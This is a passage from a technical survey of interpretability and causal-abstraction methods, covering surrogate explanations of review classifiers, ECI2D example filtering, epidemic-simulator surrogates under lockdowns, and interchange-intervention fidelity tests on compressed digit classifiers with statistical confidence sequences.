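The blocks aren't perfectly separate either. In a review with loud music, friendly waiters and delicious pasta, the word "loud" mattered most through the noise block, as it should, but "delicious" also had an influence through the service block. In another test, Wu and colleagues set the food to unknown, which weakened the correlation between food labels and predicted ratings by 57.5%. Correlations for the other concepts also changed, and Wu and colleagues suggest reducing such side effects in future work. Some of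 that change may be legitimate, because good food and good service may often occur together. Removing the influence of food could then weaken the correlation between service and ratings even if the service block worked perfectly.

### Replacing human edits with cheaper ones

Few datasets have thousands of human rewrites, so Wu and colleagues also trained surrogates on sampled pairs. They paired each review with another real review whose labels differed on only one concept. The two reviews can also differ in anything the labels don't cover, such as the restaurant, the price and the length.

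For BERT, the input version had an error of 0.63 when trained on sampled pairs and 0.45 when trained on human edits. The best earlier method had an error of 0.74, so the sampled pairs gave nearly two fifths of the improvement that human edits gave. There were many more sampled pairs than human-edited ones (74,574 compared with 19,684), and averaging over many pairs probably removes some of the irrelevant differences.

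A language model can also write the edit. Wu and colleagues showed GPT-3 six examples of human edits, asked it to make the same kind of change to a new review, and ran the black box on the result. This method uses no surrogate, so all the error comes from differences between the generated edit and the human one. The L2 errors were 0.48 for RoBERTa, 0.43 for GPT-2 and 0.49 for the LSTM, which is slightly worse than the hidden-state surrogate for the first two and better for the third.

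GPT-3's error depends heavily on the quality of its examples. When Wu and colleagues gave it sampled pairs as examples, its error for the LSTM rose from 0.49 to 0.76, while the hidden-state surrogate's rose only from 0.54 to 0.64. GPT-3 had learned from the examples that an "edit" could be a completely new review. In one case, the original described a couple who had looked forward to their visit and left disappointed by average food, and GPT-3 replaced it with a single sentence that praised the service and called the food alright.

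Generating about 4,000 edits with GPT-3 cost roughly $50 in 2022, and a current model would probably follow instructions like these more reliably. An auditor who can query the black box may therefore be better off running it on generated edits than training a surrogate. The surrogate is still useful when an explanation has to be fast and cheap, because it needs no text generation once trained.

### Whether an edit changes only its target

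The black box's response to a rewritten review shows how it behaves on that text, but the response can be attributed to one concept only if the rewrite changed nothing else. In 99% of the edits, a majority of labellers agreed that the target concept had the intended value. The labels also show whether any of the other three concepts changed, but not whether anything else did.

The random sample of edit pairs that Abraham and colleagues publish contains some clear failures. In one pair, the reviewers "hated" their afternoon at a restaurant in the first version and "loved" it in the second. The workers labelled the ambiance negative in the first and unknown in the second, so the pair counts as the removal of a complaint about ambiance. The human rating rose by four stars, from one to five, while the average for this kind of change is 0.91 stars. Another edit was supposed to add a complaint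 about noise to a sentence describing the place as a hotel restaurant, but it also dropped the word "hotel", so a classifier that scores hotel restaurants lower would respond to both changes.

A surrogate trained on such pairs can learn the same faults. If workers who remove a complaint about ambiance often make the whole review more cheerful, the surrogate will learn that removing the complaint has a large effect. Its test score won't drop, because the test pairs come from workers doing the same editing task.

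Different edits can also correctly achieve the same goal. In 176 cases, two edits had the same starting review and the same goal. Most of the pairs with clear ratings differed by at most one star. An explanation method receives only the goal, so even a perfect one can't predict which wording a worker will choose, and its error can't be zero. Running each classifier on both edits would show how much of the surrogates' remaining error is unavoidable, but Abraham and colleagues compared only the human ratings.

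Even perfect edits measure only one kind of causal effect, the controlled direct effect, which DiConStruct also computes. Workers kept the other concepts fixed, so the measured effect of bad service excludes any effect it might have had on the diner's opinion of the food.

To measure total effects, a benchmark builder could instead start from an explicit SCM. The builder would sample the circumstances of a meal, compute the concepts from the SCM's equations, and have a language model write the review. To get a counterfactual text with known causes, the builder would change one concept, recompute those downstream of it, and have the model write the review again. The concepts would be correct by construction, but someone would still have to check that the text expressed them and added nothing else.

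### An open model standing in for a closed one

Wu and colleagues could train their surrogate because they had the black box's weights and thousands of edits. Researchers who want to understand a commercial language model often study an open one instead and hope that the two work alike. Chlenski and colleagues ran their sentence-deletion tests with this use in mind. They define a model's preference on a yes/no question, and its response to a deletion, as

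```
preference:  ℓ(x) = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)
response:    Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)
```

Both require only the probabilities of a few possible answers, which some companies provide. The study leaves out Claude and the GPT-5 family because their providers don't share these probabilities.

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' preferences, and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their responses. Across all datasets and model pairs, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons.

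On BoolQ, splitting the questions by their true answer removed most of the gap. When Chlenski and colleagues also kept only questions that both models answered correctly, the order reversed. Among questions whose answer was yes, the medians were 0.214 for preferences and 0.559 for responses. This selection removes every case in which the models favour different answers and narrows the range of preferences, which can lower a correlation by itself. Still, the result undermines the simple reading that models agree on answers while disagreeing on reasons.

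A squared correlation is also more lenient than the error measure in CEBaB. It gives a perfect score of 1 to a surrogate whose responses are all half as large as the original's, or all the same size but with the opposite sign. It suits a user who wants to rank sentences by importance and has checked the sign, but not one who needs to know how much an answer will change.

In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the other two thirds, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence in its own answer didn't help identify the prompts on which it was reliable.

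For the open models, the researchers could also examine what each deletion did inside the network. The size of the change in the final internal state was largely consistent across models, with a median squared correlation of 0.843, but how closely that change lined up with the direction that separates yes from no was much less consistent (0.201).

Deleting a sentence is a cruder intervention than rewriting it, because deletion shows that the sentence matters but not what would happen if its content were different. Chlenski and colleagues also warn that a prompt with a piece missing may be unlike anything in the training data.

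### Testing reasoning by running it as a program

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, apply the terms "distillation" and "intervention" to a different problem, selecting good worked examples for a language model's prompt. "Distillation" here means that selection, so there is no surrogate of a predictor. Language models often answer better when given such examples, and a model can write them itself. Developers usually keep the examples that reach the right answer, but a model may guess or remember an answer and then invent reasoning to fit it. Checking the answer alone can't detect this.

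Their method, ECI2D, adds a second check:

1. Have a language model turn the reasoning into a short Python program.
2. Find training problems with the same logical structure, three by default.
3. Put the numbers from each of those problems into the program, without changing its steps, and run it.
4. Keep the example if the program gives the right answer often enough.

The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems and the share of training examples each filter kept. GSM-Symbolic contains altered versions of the GSM8K problems, and its P2 set is the hardest.

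| Filter | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Symbolic P2 | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 91.6% | 86.5% | 58.1% | 93% |
| Right answer, with programs shown | 84.9% | 86.2% | 62.1% | 90% |
| ECI2D | 91.7% | 89.8% | 65.3% | 57% |

The seven-point gain on the hardest set is substantial, and the second row suggests that only part of it comes from showing programs in the prompt. However, the result depends on the number of similar problems. With five instead of three, accuracy on P2 fell to 56.3%, lower than with the simplest filter. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to less similar problems, on which sound programs fail, and to less varied examples.

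The method probably doesn't identify faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that actually produced the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test isn't enough to show that reasoning is faithful. A model could remember an answer and then write down a correct textbook method, which would also work on similar problems.

They do claim that faithful reasoning has to pass the filter, and this also seems wrong. Suppose a model adds up all the numbers in every problem and says so. Its explanation is perfectly faithful, but the method it describes will give wrong answers on most other problems, so the filter will discard it. The filter selects reasoning that is correct in general, which is sensible to include in a prompt.

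The intervention happens in a Python interpreter, but faithfulness concerns the language model. To test whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning, one has to alter the reasoning and run the same model again, as Somov and colleagues did with marking rubrics.

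## Surrogates of an epidemic simulator under lockdown

A simulator is much easier to intervene on than a restaurant review because its settings are explicit, and a tester can change one partway through a run without changing the others. A large simulator is still a black box in practice, since few people could predict its output by reading the code.

Dyer and colleagues distilled an epidemic simulator into simpler models, called surrogates, and compared these with the simulator under lockdowns. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (2024) is a conference version that extends the 2023 study. The simulator is agent-based, which means it tracks each person separately. Such programs can be too slow for policymakers who want to test many policies, so the surrogates are mainly meant to save time. Dyer and colleagues suggest that they can also help explain the simulator.

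### The epidemic and the lockdown

Each cell of a square grid is one person, who is susceptible, infected or recovered. At every step the simulator updates everyone at once:

- A susceptible person with k infected neighbours, out of four, becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k.
- An infected person recovers with probability β.
- A recovered person becomes susceptible again with probability γ.

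If α is 0.2, for example, someone with two infected neighbours has a risk of 1 − 0.8², or 36%, at each step.

This simulator is an SCM. Its endogenous variables are the share of people infected at the start, the three rates at each step, and the state of the grid at each step. The exogenous variables include the random numbers that determine what happens to each person. Without an intervention, the rates stay the same for the whole run.

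A lockdown is an intervention that sets α to 0 for about five steps, starting between steps 5 and 10. Nobody catches the disease during that time, but infected people still recover. Dyer and colleagues admit that this is a crude model of a lockdown.

### Three surrogates

The surrogates predict only how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered at each step, without tracking individuals. They do this in three ways.

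**Equations.** This surrogate uses the standard equations for an epidemic in a population that mixes freely, then draws random counts to match. S, I and R are the shares of people in each state:

```
dS/dt = γR − αIS        dI/dt = αIS − βI        dR/dt = βI − γR
```

A recurrent neural network processes the rates one step at a time, keeps a running memory, and outputs the probabilities of the three states. It has no epidemiology built in.

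**Hybrid.** The equations run first, and a recurrent network turns their output into the final prediction.

Only the first surrogate has equations that a person can read. The others each have 13,798 trained parameters, so they approximate the simulator quickly but do not explain it.

### The state map and the intervention map

The state map, τ, reduces a full grid to three counts, which discards everyone's position. A hundred infected people packed into one corner give the same counts as a hundred scattered across the grid, although the scattered ones have more susceptible neighbours to infect.

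The intervention map, ω, turns an intervention on the simulator into one on the surrogate. It can't just copy the parameter values, because α means different things in the two models. On the grid, α is the risk from each infected neighbour, while in the equations it multiplies the infected share of the whole population. Suppose 1% of people are infected, scattered at random, and the grid's α is 0.2. A susceptible person's risk is then about 0.8% per step, and the equations need an α of 0.8 to match it. Later, infected people cluster and the best value changes.

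Dyer and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to convert the simulator's three rates into the surrogate's. The starting share of infections and the lockdown dates stay the same, and the surrogate's α is also 0 during a lockdown.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses a stricter scheme, in which the state map determines the intervention map. Some interventions on the detailed model then have no counterpart and are excluded. Infecting one particular person on the grid would be an example, since the three counts don't identify anyone. The surrogate's rates would also have to equal the simulator's, because the state map of Dyer and colleagues leaves the rates unchanged. Without that requirement, the surrogate can fit the counts better, but a reader can no longer treat its α as the infection risk on the grid.

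Dyer and colleagues choose the state map in advance instead of learning it. They argue that policymakers generally know which totals they care about, such as the number of displaced people at each location in a simulator of forced migration.

Letting an algorithm choose the state map by minimising error alone would be risky. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) show in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* that a model with a single possible state has zero error, because the state map turns every result of the detailed model into that state. Their simplified model of smoking and health has an error of 0.385, so the algorithm would choose the single-state model over it. They propose also measuring how much information is lost when the simple model's results are translated back into detailed ones.

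### Abstraction error and training

If the surrogate is perfect, two routes lead to the same distribution of counts. One is to intervene on the simulator, run it and count people. The other is to translate the intervention and run the surrogate. The abstraction error measures how far apart the results are:

```
error = average, over interventions i drawn from η, of
        KL( τ(simulator under i)  ‖  surrogate under ω(i) )
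```

Here η is a probability distribution over interventions, chosen by the user. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the surrogate assigns lower probability to the simulator's results than the simulator does. This is close to the definition of interventional fidelity in the first section, with η in place of Π, but it compares whole distributions because the two models use separate random numbers and their individual runs can't be paired.

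Training goes like this:

1. Draw 1,000 interventions from η, run the simulator once under each, and record the counts. Set aside 200 of the runs for validation.
2. Take 50 of the other runs and translate their interventions with the current intervention map.
3. Calculate how probable the surrogate makes the recorded counts, then adjust the surrogate and the intervention map together to raise that probability.
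4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the validation error has stopped improving for 20 passes through the data.

Raising the probability that the surrogate assigns to the recorded counts also lowers the KL divergence. This is the average of ln P − ln Q over the simulator's results, where P is the probability under the simulator and Q is the probability under the surrogate. P is usually impossible to calculate for a complex simulator, but training can ignore it because it doesn't depend on the surrogate.

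Dyer and colleagues trained each surrogate in two ways that differed only in η. The first varied the starting share and rates from run to run without any lockdowns, and the second added lockdowns. Both used 1,000 runs, so the amount of data can't explain the difference in results.

### Results with and without lockdowns

The table gives the median squared error over five repeats, in units of 0.1. Lower is better.

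| Surrogate | Training | Tests with lockdowns | Tests without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | With lockdowns | 3.35 | 3.59 |
| Hybrid | Without | 18.47 | 2.52 |
| Recurrent network | With lockdowns | 3.48 | 4.13 |
| Recurrent network | Without | 49.44 | 2.95 |
| Equations | With lockdowns | 8.15 | 18.42 |
| Equations | Without | 22.39 | 4.36 |

Training with lockdowns cut the hybrid's error on the lockdown tests by a factor of 5.5 and the recurrent network's by a factor of 14. Both factors would probably be larger on actual lockdowns alone, because the tests include some runs without a lockdown, which the surrogates trained without lockdowns predict well.

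Someone choosing a surrogate by its error on runs without lockdowns would rank the recurrent network trained without lockdowns second of the six, although it performs worst on the lockdown tests.

The scale of these errors is unclear. The error can't exceed 2 under the published formula, but one is reported as 49.44 in units of 0.1, which is 4.94. The ratios between errors should still be meaningful if Dyer and colleagues calculated every entry the same way.

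They describe the loss of accuracy on ordinary runs from training with lockdowns as minor. That is fair for the hybrid and the recurrent network, whose errors on those runs rose by about 40%, but the error of the equations more than quadrupled, from 4.36 to 18.42. Apparently no single conversion of the rates suits the equations both with and without a lockdown. The conversion network is also limited to rates between 0 and 1. By the earlier calculation, matching the early spread on a grid with α above 0.25 would require a rate above 1, so this limit may account for some of the error.

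One example shows how a bad surrogate could mislead a policymaker. With a lockdown at step 7, infections in the simulator fell, and the hybrid trained with lockdowns predicted this accurately. The hybrid trained without them predicted that the lockdown would temporarily raise infections and that the epidemic would then roughly return to its usual course. The equations inside the hybrid can't produce this rise, because when α is 0, infections can only fall. The mistake must come from the recurrent network that processes their output, which had never been trained on such a sudden fall.

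Dyer and colleagues also checked how the surrogates ranked policies. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections over the whole run than no lockdown. In five repeats, the recurrent network trained without lockdowns never ranked "no lockdown" worst and once ranked it best. None of the surrogates trained with lockdowns ranked it best, though the equations failed to rank it worst in two of the five repeats. Dyer and colleagues suggest using the ranking as a benchmark in future work, which seems sensible because someone choosing between policies needs the right order more than the exact counts.

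The conference version adds a simulator of grass, sheep and wolves, in which the intervention reintroduces bears at a chosen time. Training with the intervention halved the recurrent network's squared error on interventional tests, from 3.30 to 1.65 (in units of 100), but lowered the hybrid's only from 2.23 to 1.79, so the hybrid was no longer the best surrogate. Standard population equations fitted this simulator badly, with an error of 41.84 even after training with the intervention, so building them into the hybrid may not have helped much. Training with the intervention produced larger gains on a second measure, based on the probability each surrogate assigned to the simulator's results.

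### What ordinary runs leave out

In a footnote to the 2023 version, Dyer and colleagues call their label "observational" a misnomer. They set the starting share and the rates from outside in every training run, so both kinds of surrogate learned from interventions.

The label is still reasonable. Nothing else in the simulator affects both these settings and the later infections, so setting them gives the same results as observing runs in which they happened to have those values. The drug example was different because the patients' natural resistance affected both who got the drug and who survived.

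The rates never change during an ordinary run, so the rate at step 1 always equals the rate at step 8, just as one feature in the opening example could be an exact copy of the other. A recurrent network could therefore predict the infections at step 8 from the rates at step 1 without increasing its training error. A lockdown makes the two rates differ, and the network's predictions then go wrong.

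The equations can't make this particular mistake, because infections at each step depend on the current rates. But ordinary runs may not reveal those rates very precisely. Consider two invented sets of rates for the equations:

| α, β, γ | Infected in the long run | Infected after five steps of lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 16.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 16.7% | 5.5% |

Both epidemics settle at the same level, because that level depends only on the ratios between the rates. In a lockdown only recovery matters, and people recover twice as fast in the first epidemic. The early steps of an ordinary run give some evidence of speed, because the first epidemic also settles faster. But a surrogate can get the speed somewhat wrong and still fit most of a long run.

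Training with lockdowns fixes these problems for the lockdowns in η. Dyer and colleagues drew the test lockdowns from the same distribution, so the tests don't cover a lockdown that starts at step 20, lasts twice as long, or only halves α.

A user who wants to try such policies can add them to η and rerun the simulator, but that takes time. The surrogates ran about three times as fast as the simulator. After 1,000 simulator runs for training, a user would need to run the surrogate 1,500 times before it saved any time overall, even ignoring the 20 minutes or so needed to train it. The savings could be greater with a slower simulator.

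### The probabilistic bound

A low average error can hide an intervention that the surrogate predicts badly. Dyer and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens:

```
P( KL for a random intervention ≥ ε )  ≤  average cross-entropy / ε
```

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which applies to any quantity that is never negative. For instance, if the average income in a town is 30,000, at most a tenth of residents can earn 300,000 or more. Similarly, if the average KL divergence is 2, at most a fifth of interventions can have a divergence of 10 or more.

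The average KL divergence usually can't be calculated, so the bound uses the cross-entropy, which is the KL divergence plus the simulator's own randomness. Dyer and colleagues can estimate the cross-entropy by averaging −ln Q over test runs. It is about 1,987 for the hybrid trained with lockdowns, so the bound is above 100%, and useless, for any ε below that.

The cross-entropy is 8,396 for the hybrid trained without lockdowns and 1,987 for the one trained with them. The simulator's randomness contributes equally to both, so the difference of 6,409 is a difference in abstraction error, and the average divergence of the hybrid trained without lockdowns must be at least 6,409. For the hybrid trained with lockdowns, the bound allows a divergence that large on up to 1,987 / 6,409, or 31%, of interventions. The test results suggest that this hybrid does far better, but the bound doesn't establish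 it.

So the experiments support the claim that these surrogates behave consistently "with high probability" much more than the theorem does. Even a perfect surrogate would have a cross-entropy above zero, because the simulator is random. The bound also concerns only the share of interventions drawn from η that go badly, and doesn't identify which ones.

### Average or worst case

Beckers and colleagues use the maximum error across interventions instead of an average, so that a large error on one intervention can't be hidden by small errors on others. Zennaro and colleagues treat the maximum as one option among several, including a weighted average. Several of the researchers behind the epidemic study also used the maximum in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024). *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) adds a separate choice of how to measure error across background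 conditions, which most earlier work had held fixed. A surrogate could then be judged under the worst background conditions as well as the worst intervention.

Averaging the error over interventions lets policymakers weight them. Dyer and colleagues point out that the average is also easier to minimise than the worst case, since a random batch of runs gives an estimate of it. Finding the worst case means searching over every combination of rates, starting share and date, and a finite number of simulator runs can miss it. The worst case may also occur under a policy that nobody would consider.

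A policymaker searches for the policy with the best predicted outcome instead of drawing one at random from η, and so tends to choose policies for which the surrogate is too optimistic. Suppose there are six possible start dates for a lockdown. One surrogate has an error of 1 on five of them and 13 on the sixth, while another has an error of 4 on all six. The first has the lower average error, 3 compared with 4. But if its large error makes the sixth date look much better than it is, a policymaker using that surrogate to find the best date will choose the sixth.

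Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed a similar problem by training their surrogates against the worst shift in the data. For the epidemic, it would be easier to report the largest error for each start date among the 1,000 test runs, which Dyer and colleagues don't do. A policymaker can also use the surrogate to shortlist a few policies, then run the original simulator on those before choosing one.

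## Compressed digit classifiers under internal interventions

A neural network is itself an SCM, so overwriting any of its activations during a run is an intervention. There are thousands of these activations, compared with the few settings that can be changed in an epidemic simulator.

What value to write in is less obvious. Setting an activation to 40 shows little if it doesn't normally exceed 5. In 2020, Geiger and co-authors proposed copying the value from the network's run on a different input, which they called an interchange intervention. Wu and colleagues used these interventions to train surrogates of review classifiers. To measure fidelity, a tester makes matching interventions in the original and the surrogate and compares their outputs.

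### How a swap tests a surrogate

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The surrogate adds the first two, stores the result as S, and then adds the third. To find out whether certain activations in the network play the role of S, a tester can do this:

1. Run the surrogate on (4, 5, 6) and record S, which is 9.
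2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace S with 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
3. Make the same swap in the network, copying the activations that are supposed to match S.

If the network also outputs 12, the two models agree on this swap. If those activations held only the first number, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Ordinary runs couldn't distinguish these cases, because both models always add correctly.

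Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define a score for this, interchange intervention accuracy:

```
accuracy = share of input pairs (b, s) for which
           original(b, activations copied from s)  =  surrogate(b, variable copied from s)
```

This is interventional fidelity with swaps as the interventions and a simple match or mismatch as the measure of disagreement.

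The smallest example is a network that outputs "yes" when both of its inputs are 1. It computes h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. The surrogate stores x₁ and x₂ separately and checks that both are 1. The two models agree on all four possible inputs.

When both models run on (0, 1), but with h₁ and the surrogate's x₁ copied from a run on (1, 0), the surrogate has two 1s and answers "yes", while the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and answers "no". The two disagree on six of the 32 possible swaps, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%, although observational fidelity is perfect. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on one such swap, which raised this accuracy to 100% without changing the network's answers on ordinary inputs. Because this training changes the network to fit the surrogate, it doesn't help someone who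 has to explain a network as it is.

### A layer of 512 units, cut down

Asiaee applied the test to classifiers of handwritten digits in a single-author preprint of July 2026. The original network has two hidden layers of 512 units each and is more than 98% accurate on MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Each surrogate is a copy that keeps only 64, 128 or 256 units of the second layer. Asiaee chose and replaced the dropped units in four ways:

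- Hard pruning sets them to zero.
- Affine replacement estimates each one as a weighted sum of retained units plus a constant.
- Variance-based pruning drops the units whose activations vary least across the training images.
- Random pruning drops units at random.

When the builder replaces a unit's activation with a constant, the remaining weights can absorb that constant. For example, if the next layer adds 0.4 times the unit's activation and the builder fixes that activation at 2, deleting the unit and adding 0.8 to the next layer's constant has the same effect. Like the simplified transformers of Friedman and colleagues, these surrogates are altered copies of the original.

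For each test, Asiaee drew two images and ran both models on the first. Each retained unit then took its value from the second image with probability p. The swaps were the same in both models, and the dropped units in the original model kept their values from the first image. The table gives the share of tests on which the two models chose the same digit, with p = 0.1 before the arrow and p = 0.5 after it.

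| Method | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine replacement | 0.929 → 0.462 | 0.956 → 0.483 | 0.984 → 0.559 |
| Variance-based pruning | 0.633 → 0.364 | 0.917 → 0.493 | 0.990 → 0.689 |
| Random pruning | n/a → 0.278 | n/a → 0.401 | 0.954 → 0.521 |
| Hard pruning | n/a → 0.105 | n/a → 0.104 | n/a → 0.105 |

The model pruned to 256 units by variance looks nearly perfect at p = 0.1, but at p = 0.5 it disagrees with the original on almost a third of tests. No compressed model reaches 0.90 at p = 0.5.

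The hard-pruning scores are suspicious. Even when Asiaee kept 384 of the 512 units and set p to 0.1, hard pruning scored 0.101, about what guessing among ten digits would give, while random pruning scored 0.988. Asiaee doesn't explain this, and a mistake in building the hard-pruned networks seems as likely as a real failure of the method.

The other scores probably fall because the dropped units are redundant only when all the units respond to the same image. On an ordinary image, all 512 units respond to the same digit, so half of them are enough to identify it. After a swap at p = 0.5 with 256 retained units, about 128 units in the original come from the second image and 384 from the first, while in the surrogate about 128 come from each. The original therefore tends to predict the first digit, while the surrogate could predict either.

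The same arithmetic makes the 0.990 less impressive. At p = 0.1, a swap replaces only about 26 of the original's 512 units, which would seldom change its answer. Two models that agree on ordinary images will then mostly agree after the swap, even if they respond to it differently. Asiaee doesn't report how often the swaps changed the original's answer, so it's unclear how much the score measures beyond observational fidelity. Scores for different sizes also aren't quite comparable, because with 64 retained units the same p replaces only about six units in the original.

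The damage hardly affects accuracy on ordinary images. An earlier paper, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026), used the same network design and pruned the network to 256 units by variance. Averaged over ten random seeds, the pruned network was 97.9% accurate on test images, but its interchange intervention accuracy at p = 0.5 was 77.6%. The 77.6% figure is almost nine points above the newer preprint's result for what appears to be the same test. The score varied by only about one point between seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the newer preprint gives no other explanation.

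The earlier paper also found a flaw in choosing units by variance. Doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but quadruples the unit's variance. When Asiaee randomly rescaled the units of a small image classifier by factors between 0.01 and 100, variance-based pruning chose units that overlapped with its previous choice no more than two random sets would. Multiplying each unit's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights fixes the problem, because the two changes cancel out.

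### The choice of measure

Comparing only the chosen digits ignores how confident the models are. An alternative is the KL divergence between the probabilities they give, capped so that it stays between 0 and 1. Here are two invented cases in which only the digits 3 and 8 are possible:

| Original: 3, 8 | Surrogate: 3, 8 | Label mismatch | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 60%, 40% | 0 | 0.23 |
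| 51%, 49% | 49%, 51% | 1 | less than 0.001 |

The surrogate in the top row is much less confident than the original, but the label comparison does not detect this. In the bottom row, the two models are almost identical, yet the label comparison records a complete failure.

For one compressed model, which Asiaee doesn't identify, fidelity at p = 0.5 was 0.674 by labels and 0.578 by capped KL divergence, a difference too large to be sampling error. At p = 0.2 and below, scores were between 0.94 and 0.99 on every measure Asiaee used, and the measures differed by less than the margin of error. Labels and KL are on different scales, so the lower KL score at p = 0.5 doesn't make KL the stricter or better measure. But if the required fidelity were 0.60, this model would pass by labels and fail by KL, so the measure has to be fixed before the test.

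### How many tests are enough

All these scores are averages over a sample of swaps, so another sample would give slightly different ones. Researchers who intervene inside networks often report only the average. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that such findings are noisy estimates, and show that small changes in the data can lead to very different accounts of which parts of a network matter.

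The simplest remedy is a Hoeffding interval, which works for any score between 0 and 1 as long as the tests are independent. With n tests and an allowed error rate δ, the true average lies within this distance of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ:

```
half-width = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )        so        n = ln(2/δ) / (2 × half-width²)
```

For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, n is ln(40) / 0.005, or 738 tests. Halving the half-width takes four times as many.

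The guarantee holds only if the tester fixes n in advance. Suppose the tester checks the result after every 100 tests and stops as soon as the whole interval is above 0.90. Each interval by itself has at most a 5% chance of missing the true value, but every check is another chance for a run of lucky results to push the interval above 0.90, so the chance of a false claim can be well above 5%.

A confidence sequence solves this. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals that are valid at every sample size simultaneously. With 95% confidence, none of them misses the true value, so the tester can look at any time and stop for any reason. Asiaee builds a simple one by dividing the 5% among all possible sample sizes:

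```
δₙ = 0.05 × 6 / (π²n²)        half-width after n tests = √( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) )
```

The factor 6/π² makes the shares add up to exactly 5%. Dividing the 5% this way widens the interval. After 738 tests the half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 4,172 tests. Asiaee needed that many to certify a fidelity of 0.95 (to put the whole interval above 0.95) even when comparing the uncompressed network with itself, which produced no disagreements.

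### Betting against a low score

The width from Hoeffding's formula depends only on the number of tests, so a long run of perfect agreement gives the same width as mixed results, even though such a run is strong evidence of high fidelity. The width of Asiaee's second kind of confidence sequence also depends on how much the results vary.

To test the claim that the models disagree 10% of the time, the method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on agreement. At the largest stake allowed, each agreement multiplies the money by 1.05 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. If the claim is true, the game is fair, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. The tester can reject the claim once the money reaches 20, and 62 agreements in a row are enough to get there. The method repeats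 this test for every possible disagreement rate and keeps the rates it hasn't rejected.

The table shows how many tests each kind of sequence needed for surrogates with 256 units at p = 0.1.

| Surrogate | Fidelity certified | Hoeffding | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Variance-based pruning | 0.95 | 6,888 | 252 |
| Affine replacement | 0.90 | 1,219 | 93 |
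| Affine replacement | 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |

Betting also helps compare surrogates. When Asiaee tested two of them on the same swaps at p = 0.5, affine replacement disagreed with the original 3.3 percentage points less often than random pruning did. The margin of error was 6.7 points with Hoeffding's method and 1.6 with betting, so only betting could distinguish the difference from zero.

Asiaee checked the guarantee by running the procedure 500 times, looking at the interval after every 10 tests and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true fidelity in 96.6% of the runs, and the Hoeffding intervals contained it in all of them.

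These guarantees cover one surrogate at a time. Someone who tests twelve and reports the best is likely to pick one that was lucky. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by twelve and use a 99.6% interval for each surrogate.

### Looking for failures without distorting the score

A tester who has seen a few failures will naturally want to try more swaps like them. But averaging those results would make the surrogate look worse than it is on the original distribution of swaps. Asiaee's solution is to draw some swaps from the original distribution and the rest from one aimed at failures, then weight each result by

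```
weight = probability of the swap under the original distribution
         ÷ probability of the swap under the mixture
```

For example, suppose that 1% of swaps always cause a disagreement and the rest never do, so fidelity is 99%. The tester draws 70% of swaps as before and takes the other 30% only from those that cause a disagreement. These swaps then make up 0.7 × 1% + 30% = 30.7% of the sample, and the unweighted fidelity is 69.3%. Each of them has a weight of 0.01 / 0.307, or about 0.033, so the weighted disagreement is 0.307 × 0.033, or 1%.

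Asiaee's experiments show little benefit from aimed sampling, which learns from past failures. In one experiment, which tried to prove that a surrogate's fidelity was below 0.70, ordinary sampling took a median of 88 tests and aimed sampling took 118, though aimed sampling was faster in three of the five matched runs. That surrogate disagreed with the original on almost half of all swaps, so failures were easy to find without aiming. In the other experiment, which tried to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90, ordinary sampling took a median of 1,217 tests and aimed sampling took 3,800. Aimed sampling should be most useful for finding rare failures in a surrogate that is otherwise very good, which neither experiment tested.

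### States the network never enters

Swapping half the units between a 3 and an 8 produces a mixture that may not resemble the network's state for any image. The small "yes" network has the same problem, since no input gives it both h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, although each value occurs separately. The objection to testing decision trees on impossible records applies here too.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping the values of single units between natural states will eventually produce an unnatural state, unless the natural states form a box aligned with the units, in which every combination of values is allowed. For example, suppose the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first value from (1, 0)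 and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

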